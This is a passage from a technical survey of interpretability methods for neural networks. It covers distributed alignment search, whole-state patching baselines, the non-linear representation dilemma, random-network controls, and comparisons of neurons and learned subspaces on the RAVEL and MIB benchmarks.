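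This is strong evidence that the objective causes the excess, but a matching effect does not show that a direction is the right one. In the copying network, neuron 3 and (1, 1, 0)/√2 both match the whole state exactly, so a loss with this target is the same for both. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the illusion is defined by its mechanism, not its size. Effect size has the same limitation in GPT-2, where the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also exceeds its whole-state reference, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

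### CausalGym re-examined

Inflated effects can change how methods compare. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, ranks methods for locating linguistic variables by how strongly their swaps change the log-odds of two answers. DAS ranks highest. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided DAS's published scores by those of whole-state patching and found median ratios of 2.1 to 3.1, depending on model size.

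They also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and the source, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After they corrected the code, simple probes and differences of means came close to whole-state patching on the other 19 tasks. DAS still scored higher than every other method on all 19, at each of the five model sizes they re-ran, so the coding error does not explain its lead.

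Whole-state patching did about as well at the site where DAS scored highest in each layer as at its own best sites. Almost all of DAS's lead was therefore an excess over what the network produces at the same sites, rather than a result of finding better ones. CausalGym's own control, which subtracts a method's score on a task with arbitrary labels, gave a similar result. After this correction, the median ratio of DAS to whole-state patching was above 1 only for the two smallest of nine models.

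A published score above the whole state's doesn't always show that a direction has a larger effect. In another study, Tigges and colleagues reported that a learned direction for sentiment had 109.8% of the whole state's effect in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Tanyel and Ayvaz got 114.7% in their re-run, with an uncertainty interval of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction's effect may be no larger than the whole state's.

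### A check to report with each learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting whole-state patching beside every learned effect, in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the site. Copy the state alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and use whichever gives the site the larger contribution.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
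3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training.

In the running example, a small Qwen model is given the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and has to complete a verdict on the film. The source and base reviews have opposite sentiments. In the table, 1 is the effect of replacing the whole input.

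| Site | Learned direction | Whole-state reference | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Final state before the answer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

By the reference, "sweet" at layer 2 is more important than "cherished" at layer 10, though the learned effects alone suggest the opposite order. Almost all of the learned effect at "cherished" depends on changed attention. At the final state, no attention remains to be changed, and the excess comes entirely from the direction's geometry.

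A low ratio is not evidence against a direction, because the reference may include a second region that the learned swap does not act on. The reference can also miss information that the network spreads over three or more regions.

More importantly for the earlier experiments, the comparison requires that the correct answer after the swap be the source's own answer. This does not hold when an experimenter changes one variable and keeps another. In the rotated AND network, copying the whole hidden layer did worse than copying the correct direction because it also copied the source's second argument. The same applies to the equality and price tasks. A learned subspace should beat whole-state patching in these cases, so its higher IIA is not evidence that the score is inflated.

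IIA can also miss an inflated effect even where the comparison applies. Once whole-state patching gives the right answer on every pair, a direction that moves the output three times as far as whole-state patching gets the same score. At the final state, cross-entropy DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in only 555 of the 1,103 cases with an inflated effect.

### Activations that the network never produces

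The copying network's hidden states all have the form (x, 0, x), so it never produces (3, 2, 1), the state after the misleading swap. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often create states a network never produces naturally. A simple case is a layer of two neurons whose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that copying coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural region for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

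This gives an advantage to a rotation that matches how the variables vary. In the two-neuron layer that encodes a and b, the four possible states form a square whose sides are parallel to the two encoding directions. Copying along either direction always gives one of the four states, while copying one neuron usually gives a state that the network never produces. But a learned rotation does not guarantee that patching gives a state the network would produce. Grant and colleagues measured the distance between natural and patched activations for Boundless DAS, differences of means and sparse autoencoders, and found that all three methods produced activations that clearly departed from the natural distribution.

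Leaving the distribution can be harmless. Copying neuron 3 in the copying network gives (1, 0, 5), also an unnatural state, but it differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in neuron 1, which the output ignores. Grant and colleagues call changes in such a null space harmless to claims about the overall computation. Such changes can still undermine claims about individual weights. The state (3, 2, 1) differs from (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4), which the output weights also map to zero. Both swaps make the network output 5, but only the first preserves the route through neuron 3. After the second, neuron 2 contributes 4 of the 5 units, although it contributes nothing on any natural input.

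Grant and colleagues construct a similar case with ReLU neurons. Their network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU neurons is positive, and the third neuron is zero for every natural input. They take the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) and add the difference between the average states of the two classes, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two neurons stay at zero, but the third rises to 0.5, so the network answers "A" through a neuron that no natural input activates. Someone who checked only the answer would think the intervention had worked as intended.

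A hidden route can also go undetected until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a second input can push the answer towards a third class, C. The patched state gives A when this input is low but switches to C at 0.75, whereas no natural state switches to C below 1. Testing only low values would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far the patched states differ from natural ones.

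They also tried to reduce the departures by adding a loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended variable values. In the Alpaca price task, a small weight on this loss brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, DAS trained on this loss alone reduced the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The learned alignment also transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures reduce the risk of hidden routes but do not rule them out.

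For a base of 1 and a source of 5 in the copying network, this loss would pull the patched state towards (5, 0, 5). Copying along (1, 0, 1)/√2 produces that state, while copying neuron 3 gives a state 4 units away and copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives one 4.9 units away. Minimizing the loss would therefore favor a direction that doesn't use the idle neuron. However, the hidden states vary only along (1, 0, 1), so copying along that direction is the same as copying the whole state and can't show whether the output depends on neuron 1 or neuron 3.

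## Untrained networks as a test of the search

A high IIA can reflect what the network has learned, but it can also result from searching many subspaces and keeping the best. To separate the two, an experimenter can run the same search on a network with random weights. This network has learned no algorithm, so a score above the baseline shows how much the search can raise IIA without a learned algorithm.

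### Random neurons in wide layers

Geiger and colleagues included this control in the paper that introduced DAS. They froze randomly initialised networks and searched them for an alignment. These networks performed at chance (50% accuracy) on the equality task. The researchers varied the width of the hidden layers but kept the input at 16 numbers. They expected wider layers to contain more accidental structure that could be used to find an alignment.

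DAS could not raise IIA in small untrained networks, but it could in those whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input. Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure", but their result supports this only for small networks. In the wide ones, swapping a learned subspace made the network's answers match the algorithm's more often, even though the network could not do the task. Their figure's caption more accurately attributes the rise to a search through "a large space of random mechanisms".

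Width probably helps the search in two ways. A few random ReLU neurons carry little usable information about whether w equals x, but a weighted sum of thousands of them can approximate it. The search can then combine that direction with one that affects the output, much as it did in the copying network with the idle neuron. A wide layer also leaves more room for memorisation. An 800-dimensional subspace of 1,600 neurons has 640,000 free parameters, equal to the number of training swaps in the main equality experiment.

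The trained networks in that experiment had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer, so the control makes it unlikely that the search alone produced their near-perfect scores. The control is much weaker evidence about BERT, which has 768 activations per token and on which Geiger and colleagues did not repeat it.

### Any network and any algorithm

A rotation is only one kind of alignment map. Geiger and colleagues' formal definition allows any invertible function, and they suggested that an invertible neural network might suit variables with a non-linear code. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that this much freedom makes the definition uninformative, because some map then aligns the network perfectly with any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five conditions:

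- The inputs form a countable set, such as all sentences or all digital images of a given size.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

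Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability 1. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if some weight had one exact value, which has probability zero when weights are drawn from a continuous distribution.

The last condition excludes untrained networks from the theorem, although the paper's abstract refers to "any neural network". If the source is the same as the base, a swap changes nothing under any map, and the network gives its usual answer. If that answer is wrong, the alignment cannot be perfect. The evidence about untrained networks comes from the paper's experiments instead.

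### A lookup table inside the map

The AND network with two hidden neurons is small enough to show how the proof works. We number the inputs [0,0], [0,1], [1,0] and [1,1] from 1 to 4 and choose a map that sends the hidden state of input i to the coordinates (i, i), so each coordinate identifies the whole input. We assign the first coordinate to the variable under test and always keep the second coordinate's value from the base input.

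With [0,1] as the base and [1,1] as the source, the swap gives (4, 2). No input produces these coordinates, so we can choose which hidden state the map turns them into. We look up what the algorithm predicts for this base and source, and choose any unused state that gives the same answer. The next table does this for two correct algorithms for AND. One stores the first argument, and the other stores whether the arguments are equal, then answers "true" if they are equal and the first is true.

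| | Stores the first argument | Stores whether the arguments are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the source [1,1] | true | equal |
| Value from the base [0,1] | second argument is true | first argument is false |
| Predicted answer | true | false |
| Hidden state chosen for (4, 2) | (1, 1), with O = 0.2 | (0, 0.5), with O = −1.3 |

We can treat all twelve pairs with different inputs this way, which gives both algorithms an IIA of 100% on the same neurons and the same coordinate. The network is the same for both, and only the choice of hidden states differs. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen state into an answer.

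The full proof extends this table to infinitely many inputs and works through the network one layer at a time. The inputs are countable and the real numbers are uncountable, so a single coordinate can give every hidden state its own number. Because the network is continuous, any state that clearly produces some output is surrounded by a small region of states that produce the same output. There is therefore always an unused state available for the map.

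A rotation can't store a separate result for each base-source pair, as a lookup table could, because the swapped state is always base + P(source − base). Changing P to correct the result for one pair also changes the results for the others. In the AND network, a single angle determines the results for all sixteen pairs.

### Non-linear maps on the equality task

Sutter and colleagues tested how much of this freedom a search can use in practice. For their non-linear maps, they used reversible residual networks, or RevNets, which split a vector in two and repeatedly add a function of one part to the other. Subtracting the same functions in reverse order recovers the original vector. Adding layers or hidden units makes the map more flexible.

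On trained equality networks, these maps made both relations easy to swap in every layer, including layer 3, where no rotation can score above 75%. A RevNet can score higher there only by doing part of the comparison between a and b itself when it converts the swapped coordinates back into activations. Its high score is therefore not evidence that the network still keeps a and b separate in layer 3 in a usable form.

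The most flexible map also scored above 80% at layer 1 of untrained networks with 16 neurons per layer, and later layers were easier to align. Sutter and colleagues measured these scores on held-out swaps, so memorisation does not explain them. Layers with random weights still give different objects different activations, so a flexible map can learn to compare objects and apply the comparison to new ones. Simpler maps gradually scored higher as the networks trained.

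However, for the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA on trained networks stayed near 50% even with RevNets. When Sutter and colleagues trained a RevNet on 1.28 million swaps for this algorithm, it scored no more than 55% on those swaps. When they trained it on only 1,000, it scored above 99% on them. They conclude that the RevNet probably lacked the capacity to learn the complicated function in the proof. IIA with a practical non-linear map can therefore still rank one algorithm above another, but the ranking depends partly on which functions the map can learn.

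### Language models before and after training

The same problem appears in language models. Sutter and colleagues studied Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which have saved checkpoints from throughout training. As in the GPT-2 experiment, the model has to complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once. The algorithm stores whether the repeated name came first or second, then answers with the other name.

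Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. With a non-linear map at the middle layer, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size. It also aligned, less closely, with the two smallest models after training, although they had not learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of these small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

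The largest model began to solve the task at about training step 3,000. The type of map strongly affected how early the algorithm seemed to be present:

- A RevNet with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the untrained one.
- A RevNet with four layers also did well before the model had learned the task, but its score dipped at step 1,000. The model may mostly ignore context at that stage and predict common words.
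- RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training progressed.
- Rotations roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

This pattern makes the rotations look more trustworthy, and Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to agree but cannot justify the preference formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. The higher scores could also come from swaps that push the output too far, which can turn a mistake made by a small margin into a correct answer.

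In another test, the training and test prompts used different names, and IIA on the test prompts was low, so the learned map had depended on particular names. The non-linear maps for the equality task did generalise to new objects, probably because the same rule applies to all vectors in that task, whereas an untrained language model represents each name arbitrarily.

### What rotations can and cannot rule out

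Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Experimenters who allow only rotations assume the code is linear and will miss nonlinear ones, such as the magnitude-based codes in small recurrent networks. If they allow any invertible map, they learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect score. Between these extremes, they have no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

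Researchers who used probes had already faced this trade-off. They tried controlling for memorisation, reporting accuracy together with complexity, and measuring how compactly a probe can describe the data, but none of these settled the debate. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using a linear map if there is reason to expect a linear code and otherwise some compromise between accuracy and complexity.

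A rotation limits what the map can compute, so a search over rotations can fail, which makes its success informative. In the equality task, the 75% limit applies to the last hidden layer of any network, trained or not, whatever its width. But the search can still exploit random structure in a large layer, as the wide equality networks and the GPT-2 MLP with random weights show.

The lookup table violates another possible restriction besides linearity, the rule in the theorem by Zaghw and colleagues that blocks must not mix, because each of its coordinates depends on the entire activation vector. Zaghw and colleagues consider methods that learn the blocks without reference to a high-level algorithm, such as independent subspace analysis, which separates data into statistically independent groups of coordinates. An experimenter who fixes the blocks this way before testing an algorithm can't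 fit the map to the algorithm's predictions.

They illustrated part of this idea with autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input. Each autoencoder learned its own blocks from synthetic data. When they translated an edit to a concept from one autoencoder's blocks into another's, the edit had approximately the intended effect. It is still unclear whether such methods can find useful blocks in a language model.

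### Several algorithms for one Boolean network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique algorithm either. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied small networks and Boolean functions exhaustively. Sutter and colleagues summarise the results as showing that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it.

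This can happen even without a search, as in a hand-built network that computes whether exactly one of x1 and x2 is true. The network has two hidden neurons, H1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and H2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and it outputs "true" if H1 − 2 × H2 is greater than 0.5.

| x1 | x2 | H1 | H2 | H1 − 2 × H2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
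| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | false |

One algorithm stores "at least one is true" in H1 and "both are true" in H2, then answers "true" if the first holds and the second does not. Copying either neuron's value, or both values from different sources, always gives the answer this algorithm predicts. Another algorithm computes the final answer by the hidden layer and stores it along the direction (1, −2)/√5. Copying that component always transfers the source's answer. A third uses the whole layer to store the number of true inputs, then checks whether it equals 1. All three have an IIA of 100%, although they differ in how much computation remains after the hidden layer.

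The first algorithm gives the most detailed predictions because it also covers swaps that change only one neuron. That is a reason to prefer it, but some of these swaps create states that no input produces. For example, copying H1 from [1,1] into [0,0] gives (2, 0). The advantage shrinks if we count only states that some input produces.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such ambiguity as a deeper problem than false positives in random networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain responses. The paper argues that causal methods suffer mainly from overdetermination, where several pathways in a network are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. Testing a random network does not resolve this ambiguity, because several explanations may beat the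 baseline equally well. The paper recommends more targeted interventions that could tell them apart.

### Controls for a learned rotation

Different controls test for different errors, so passing one is no reason to skip the rest.

| Control | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace of the same size | Almost any subspace that large would work | A rare accidental direction that only a search would find |
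| Same search on an untrained network | The search succeeds without a learned algorithm | Accidental routes that exist only after training |
| Held-out inputs of the same kind | The map has memorised its training swaps | The map has learned to do the task itself |
| New names, number ranges or sentence templates | The map depends on particular items | A general route that the network does not normally use |
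| New task that should use the same variable | The map depends on one task | A shortcut that both tasks share |

A random subspace is a weak baseline for a method that keeps the best of many candidates, because it involves no optimisation. The random rotation in the Alpaca experiment, for example, shows that the choice of subspace matters, but not how high a search could score by exploiting coincidences. Testing on new inputs also has limits. The misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 passed that test because the idle route did not depend on particular names or templates.

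An untrained network is not always the strictest comparison. In the largest Pythia model, the four-layer RevNet scored lower at step 1,000 than before training, so the choice of checkpoint changes the baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests alternatives, including partly trained checkpoints, random weights in only one block, and random orthogonal transformations of a representation. It also reports that a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews above chance. Comparing trained networks with randomised ones removed some false discoveries from standard probing analyses and made the remaining effects much smaller.

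In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) make transfer between tasks central to their defence of a linear use of DAS against Sutter and colleagues' theorem. They studied how language models keep a fact separate from its counterpart in another context, such as a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting. A learned subspace of at most four dimensions controlled which colour the model named. In Qwen2.5-3B, whose activation vectors have 2,048 dimensions, choosing such a subspace involves about 8,200 free parameters. The search used only about 160 to 240 examples, so a good fit to them would mean little by itself.

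Steele and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply because their map is linear. They also measured how often random subspaces and a swap with no learned mechanism changed the answer, and counted only the improvement over these baselines. They then applied a subspace learned for one kind of context to others, including beliefs, fiction, counterfactuals and earlier times. It still controlled the answer, with a transfer index of 0.71 to 0.89 across three model families, well above random subspaces. An accidental fit to one set of prompts would be unlikely to transfer this well.

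Another test gave the model a rule that assigns objects to recipients by colour. Changing one learned subspace changed the recipient the model inferred without a matching change in the colour it reported, so the search had not simply found a general way to alter the output. The steering experiments, which added a fixed vector to the activations, compared that vector with 20 random ones of the same length. The strength of each random vector was tuned in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer than a single random draw.

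These controls address overfitting better than linearity alone does, but they do not show that the model normally uses the pathway the intervention acts through. A direction that activates a normally unused pathway could also transfer between contexts that share it. In a stricter test, Steele and colleagues tried to find separate subspaces for the real value and its counterpart, so that each could be changed without changing the other, but they only partly succeeded.

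## Neurons and learned subspaces compared on language-model tasks

In the equality network, rotated subspaces beat every set of whole neurons that Geiger and colleagues tried, but they tried very few such sets. Two later benchmarks make the comparison fairer by training two searches on the same language-model activations and the same kind of swap. One search learns which neurons to copy, and the other which subspace.

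### Changing a city's continent but not its language

*RAVEL* uses Llama 2 7B to test whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. For cities, the facts are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. In one example, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". If the part of the model's state copied from the source prompt to the base prompt encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If the base prompt is instead "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer "French" unchanged.

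All the swaps act on the residual stream, a vector of 4,096 activations, at the last token of the entity's name. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes to the source's value and how often the other attributes keep their values. A swap that does nothing scores about 50%, because it leaves every attribute intact.

The researchers learned a mask to select neurons. Like the mask in Boundless DAS, it blends base and source values and sharpens during training, but it acts on the original coordinates instead of rotated ones. Each of the 4,096 coordinates has its own adjustable weight, and a penalty favours copying fewer of them. The finished mask is a list of coordinates to copy.

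For DAS, the researchers tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and kept the size that did best on separate development data. They also trained a multi-task version of each method, which adds swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. The table shows each method's average score over five kinds of entity at its best layer.

| Part copied | New entities | New prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
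| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace found by a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masked neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Masked neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS subspace, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list, which here has 16,384 entries. It learns the list from ordinary text, without any information about the task. The researchers then chose the relevant features with a classifier rather than with swaps, so this method had a weaker training signal than the masks and DAS.

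DAS beats the masks in every comparison, but most of the scores are close to 50%, which is what a swap with no effect would score. Only the multi-task version of DAS scores far above that. The subspace found by a probe does about as well as the masked neurons, so a rotation gives an advantage only when it is learned by training on swaps.

The results for cities, tested on new cities, show where the advantage comes from.

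| Part copied | Intended attribute changed | Other attributes unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Masked neurons | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| DAS subspace | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Masked neurons, multi-task | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS subspace, multi-task | 57.1 | 89.8 |

With multi-task training, the neurons change the intended attribute slightly more often than the subspace does, but they also disturb the other attributes in more than a third of cases, compared with a tenth for the subspace. We would expect this if each coordinate contributes to several attributes. Copying enough coordinates to change the continent would then also copy part of the language and the time zone, and no choice of whole coordinates would avoid this.

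All five supervised methods have trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Some of the missing points may therefore reflect how Llama stores these facts rather than how well a method searches.

### Equal training, unequal freedom

In *RAVEL*, the masks and DAS learned from the same kind of base–source pairs with the same target answers, but they did not have equal size. A penalty controls how many neurons a mask selects, whereas researchers set the dimension of a subspace directly, and they tuned the two separately.

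A mask is also less flexible, with 4,096 adjustable numbers, while choosing a 2,048-dimensional subspace of the same layer involves about 4.2 million free parameters. As in the equality network, the best subspace can never do worse on the training swaps than the best set of neurons of the same size, so scores on new entities and templates are better evidence than training scores. The multi-task version of DAS also did well with a subspace of only about 4% of the layer's dimensions, so its lead does not depend on copying half the layer.

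The usual DAS objective also inflates effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, at the last state of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, swapping along a DAS direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole input on all 100 test pairs of a *RAVEL* task. *RAVEL*'s own score limits this problem because it counts answers instead of measuring how far each swap pushes them, and it penalises changes to other attributes.

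### The position of the right answer

*MIB* makes the same comparison on more tasks and newer models. One task consists of multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers. For example, a prompt contains the statement that a box is brown, a question about the box's colour, and the choices gray, black, white and brown, labelled A to D. In the proposed algorithm, the model first finds the position of the right choice, here the fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position.

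Suppose a source prompt labels its choices K, L, M and N, and the second is correct. If we copy the position into the base, the model should answer "B", the second letter in the base. If we copy the answer letter, it should answer "L". A method therefore has to separate the position from the letter. The table shows the IIA for the position, averaged over layers and test sets, with the best layer in brackets.

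| Part copied | Gemma 2, 2B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) |
| Masked neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) |
| Masked autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | not tested |
| Whole state | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) |

At the best layer, DAS scores 9 points higher than the masked neurons in Gemma and 18 points higher in Llama. In Qwen, comparing the best layers doesn't distinguish the methods, because copying the whole state already scores 99%. Some layer there seems to hold the position before the model has looked up the letter, so nothing else in the state interferes.

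The same thing happens with the answer letter. At Gemma's best layer, DAS reaches 97%, masked neurons 99% and the whole state 100%. Neurons do better than DAS, but only where copying the whole state would also have worked. The choice of unit matters most in layers that hold several variables at once.

*MIB* also includes three city attributes from *RAVEL*. In Gemma and Llama, DAS scores 4 to 9 points higher than the masked neurons on average. Half of the test prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should not change, so an intervention that changes nothing again scores about 50%. The masked neurons score 53% for the country in both models, barely above that baseline.

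No method does well on carries in two-digit addition. The best layer in Llama gives 65% for DAS and 58% for neurons, and the paper reports chance-level results for Gemma. This fits Dalton's failure to control a carry in longer sums. *MIB* leaves open whether the models lack this variable or encode it non-linearly.

*MIB* gave sparse autoencoders a better chance than *RAVEL* did, because it selected their features with the same kind of mask and the same swaps it used for neurons. The features still did no better than neurons overall. An autoencoder learns directions that describe the model's activations in general, and these need not match the variable being studied. DAS can fit its subspace to that variable, so *MIB* treats it as an upper reference for unsupervised methods rather than an equal competitor.

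### Later entries in the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the first outside entries for this part of *MIB*. One team submitted two extensions of DAS. The first passes the learned features through a small neural network during training, and the second only through a function that flattens large values. The table compares the second, simpler extension with the earlier methods on city attributes in Llama, with results averaged over layers.

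| Part copied | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended DAS | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| DAS subspace | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Masked neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |

The extension gains 9 to 12 points over ordinary DAS, but on carries it scores 53% against 54% for ordinary DAS. The more flexible version does about as well as the simple one on the city attributes and slightly better on the position of the right answer, where it reaches 81% in Llama.

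Neurons fall further behind in these entries, but it is unclear what the gain means. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, a problem Sutter and colleagues proved for unrestricted maps. But Arad and colleagues also state that the small network in the flexible version operates only during training. If the final swap uses an ordinary rotation, the gain would mean that plain DAS had missed better subspaces, as it did in the equality network. Testing the method on an untrained model would help distinguish these explanations.

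### Two hundred neurons for "is" or "are"

In both benchmarks, a "neuron" is any coordinate of a hidden vector, and for the tasks above that vector is the residual stream. The strongest case for neurons comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which instead examines the hidden neurons inside the MLPs, where an activation function applies to each neuron separately. Wu is also one of the developers of DAS.

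The task is subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each version, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to select neurons and 40 others to test them.

They gave each neuron a score equal to the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit, meaning the part of the network that does the task. Two tests measure its quality:

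- **Faithfulness:** set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation. The preference for the right verb should survive, which gives a score of 1.
- **Completeness:** set every neuron inside the circuit to its average instead. The preference should disappear, which gives a score of 0.

Both scores use the formula (m − m₀)/(m₁ − m₀), where m is the preference after the intervention, m₁ is the intact model's preference, and m₀ is the preference of the fully ablated model, in which every neuron is set to its average. If the intact model prefers "are" by 4 units of log-odds, the circuit alone prefers it by 3.6, and the fully ablated model has no preference, the faithfulness is 0.9.

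A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. This count treats the same neuron at two tokens as two units. Llama 3.1 has about 459,000 MLP neurons in total, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs instead of the hidden neurons, they needed about 100 times as many units. They found the same pattern in two Gemma models.

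The hidden neurons also did as well as sparse-autoencoder features, but only with a better method of computing the gradient. This method freezes parts of the network's non-linear operations at their current values and needs a single backward pass. With the older method, which averages gradients over several intermediate inputs, neurons did somewhat worse than the features. Part of the earlier evidence against neurons may therefore have come from noisy scores, and part from researchers who tested the MLP outputs and called their coordinates neurons.

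### One neuron, many coordinates

A single linear map connects an MLP's hidden neurons to its output coordinates, and the difference between them does not come from extra information in either place. Each hidden neuron writes to the residual stream along its own direction, which usually involves most of the stream's coordinates.

Suppose a stream has four coordinates and a neuron writes along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the neuron's activation rises from 0 to 4, the stream changes by (2, 2, 2, 2), and a later layer that reads along the same direction receives a change of 4. An experimenter who copies the hidden neuron transfers all of this change. Copying a single coordinate of the output transfers only 1, so the experimenter would need to copy all four coordinates to reproduce the neuron's effect.

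Conversely, if 50 hidden neurons all write along the same direction, their combined output lies along one direction in the residual stream but comes from 50 units inside the MLP. A variable can therefore occupy one rotated direction at one site and be spread over many neurons at another. The number comparison in Qwen combines both cases, with magnitudes encoded in a rotated plane that a few MLP neurons read.

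The difference in location reconciles most of the results. *RAVEL* and *MIB* find that rotated subspaces outperform individual coordinates in the residual stream, where the architecture gives the axes no special role. Arora and colleagues find that a few units are enough in the MLPs, where the activation function gives the axes a special role, but this can't be inferred from the residual-stream results, or the reverse.

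The agreement experiment also does not show that MLP neurons are better units than learned subspaces. Apart from the modified gradient, a neuron's score is Tanyel and Ayvaz's first-order effect, (w · d)(d · Δ), for that neuron's axis, and these effects add up to w · Δ in any set of perpendicular axes. "Sparse in the neuron basis" means that a few neurons contribute most of this sum. For a single base and source, the direction of Δ alone contributes all of it, because the product is then exactly w · Δ. One learned direction can therefore always be at least as compact as the neurons for one pair at one site. The advantage of the neuron axes is that they stay the same for every task and require no learning.

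Restricting the search to neurons also rules out some misleading solutions. In the copying network with the idle neuron, DAS could combine a neuron whose value is never used with one that is always zero. A mask that copies either or both of these neurons has no effect on the output, so the search would have to select the third neuron, which carries the input.

None of these three studies trains a mask and a rotation on the same MLP neurons. *RAVEL* and *MIB* compare them at other sites, and Arora and colleagues compare neurons with autoencoders but not with DAS. Subject-verb agreement also involves only one variable, and the two tests measure only whether the verb is right, not whether the 200 neurons carry the subject's number without its meaning, which *RAVEL*'s score would measure. It is therefore still unknown whether neurons or learned subspaces better isolate a variable inside an MLP.

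### Training a network to use its neurons

Training can also make neurons more meaningful. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. After they pruned the model to the parts it needed for a simple task, the remaining neurons and residual coordinates often matched natural concepts.

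When a network has few connections, a variable has fewer ways to spread over many neurons. Rotating a sparse weight matrix usually fills in its zeros, so a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours particular axes even in the residual stream, where the activation function does not.

Gao and colleagues found that greater sparsity makes a model less capable. In a post with the same title, they note that such models must be trained from scratch, and that training and running them is extremely expensive, so these results reveal little about the neurons of an ordinary model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* presents four lines of evidence that the pruning can produce circuits unlike the original computation, and warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance. Arora and colleagues' completeness test partly meets this objection, because it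 also checks that the rest of the network can't do the task alone.

### What a null result from ablation shows

Many studies look for important neurons by ablating them one at a time, which means setting each neuron's activation to zero or to its average. They then exclude any neuron whose ablation makes no difference, and the results above show when excluding it is a mistake.
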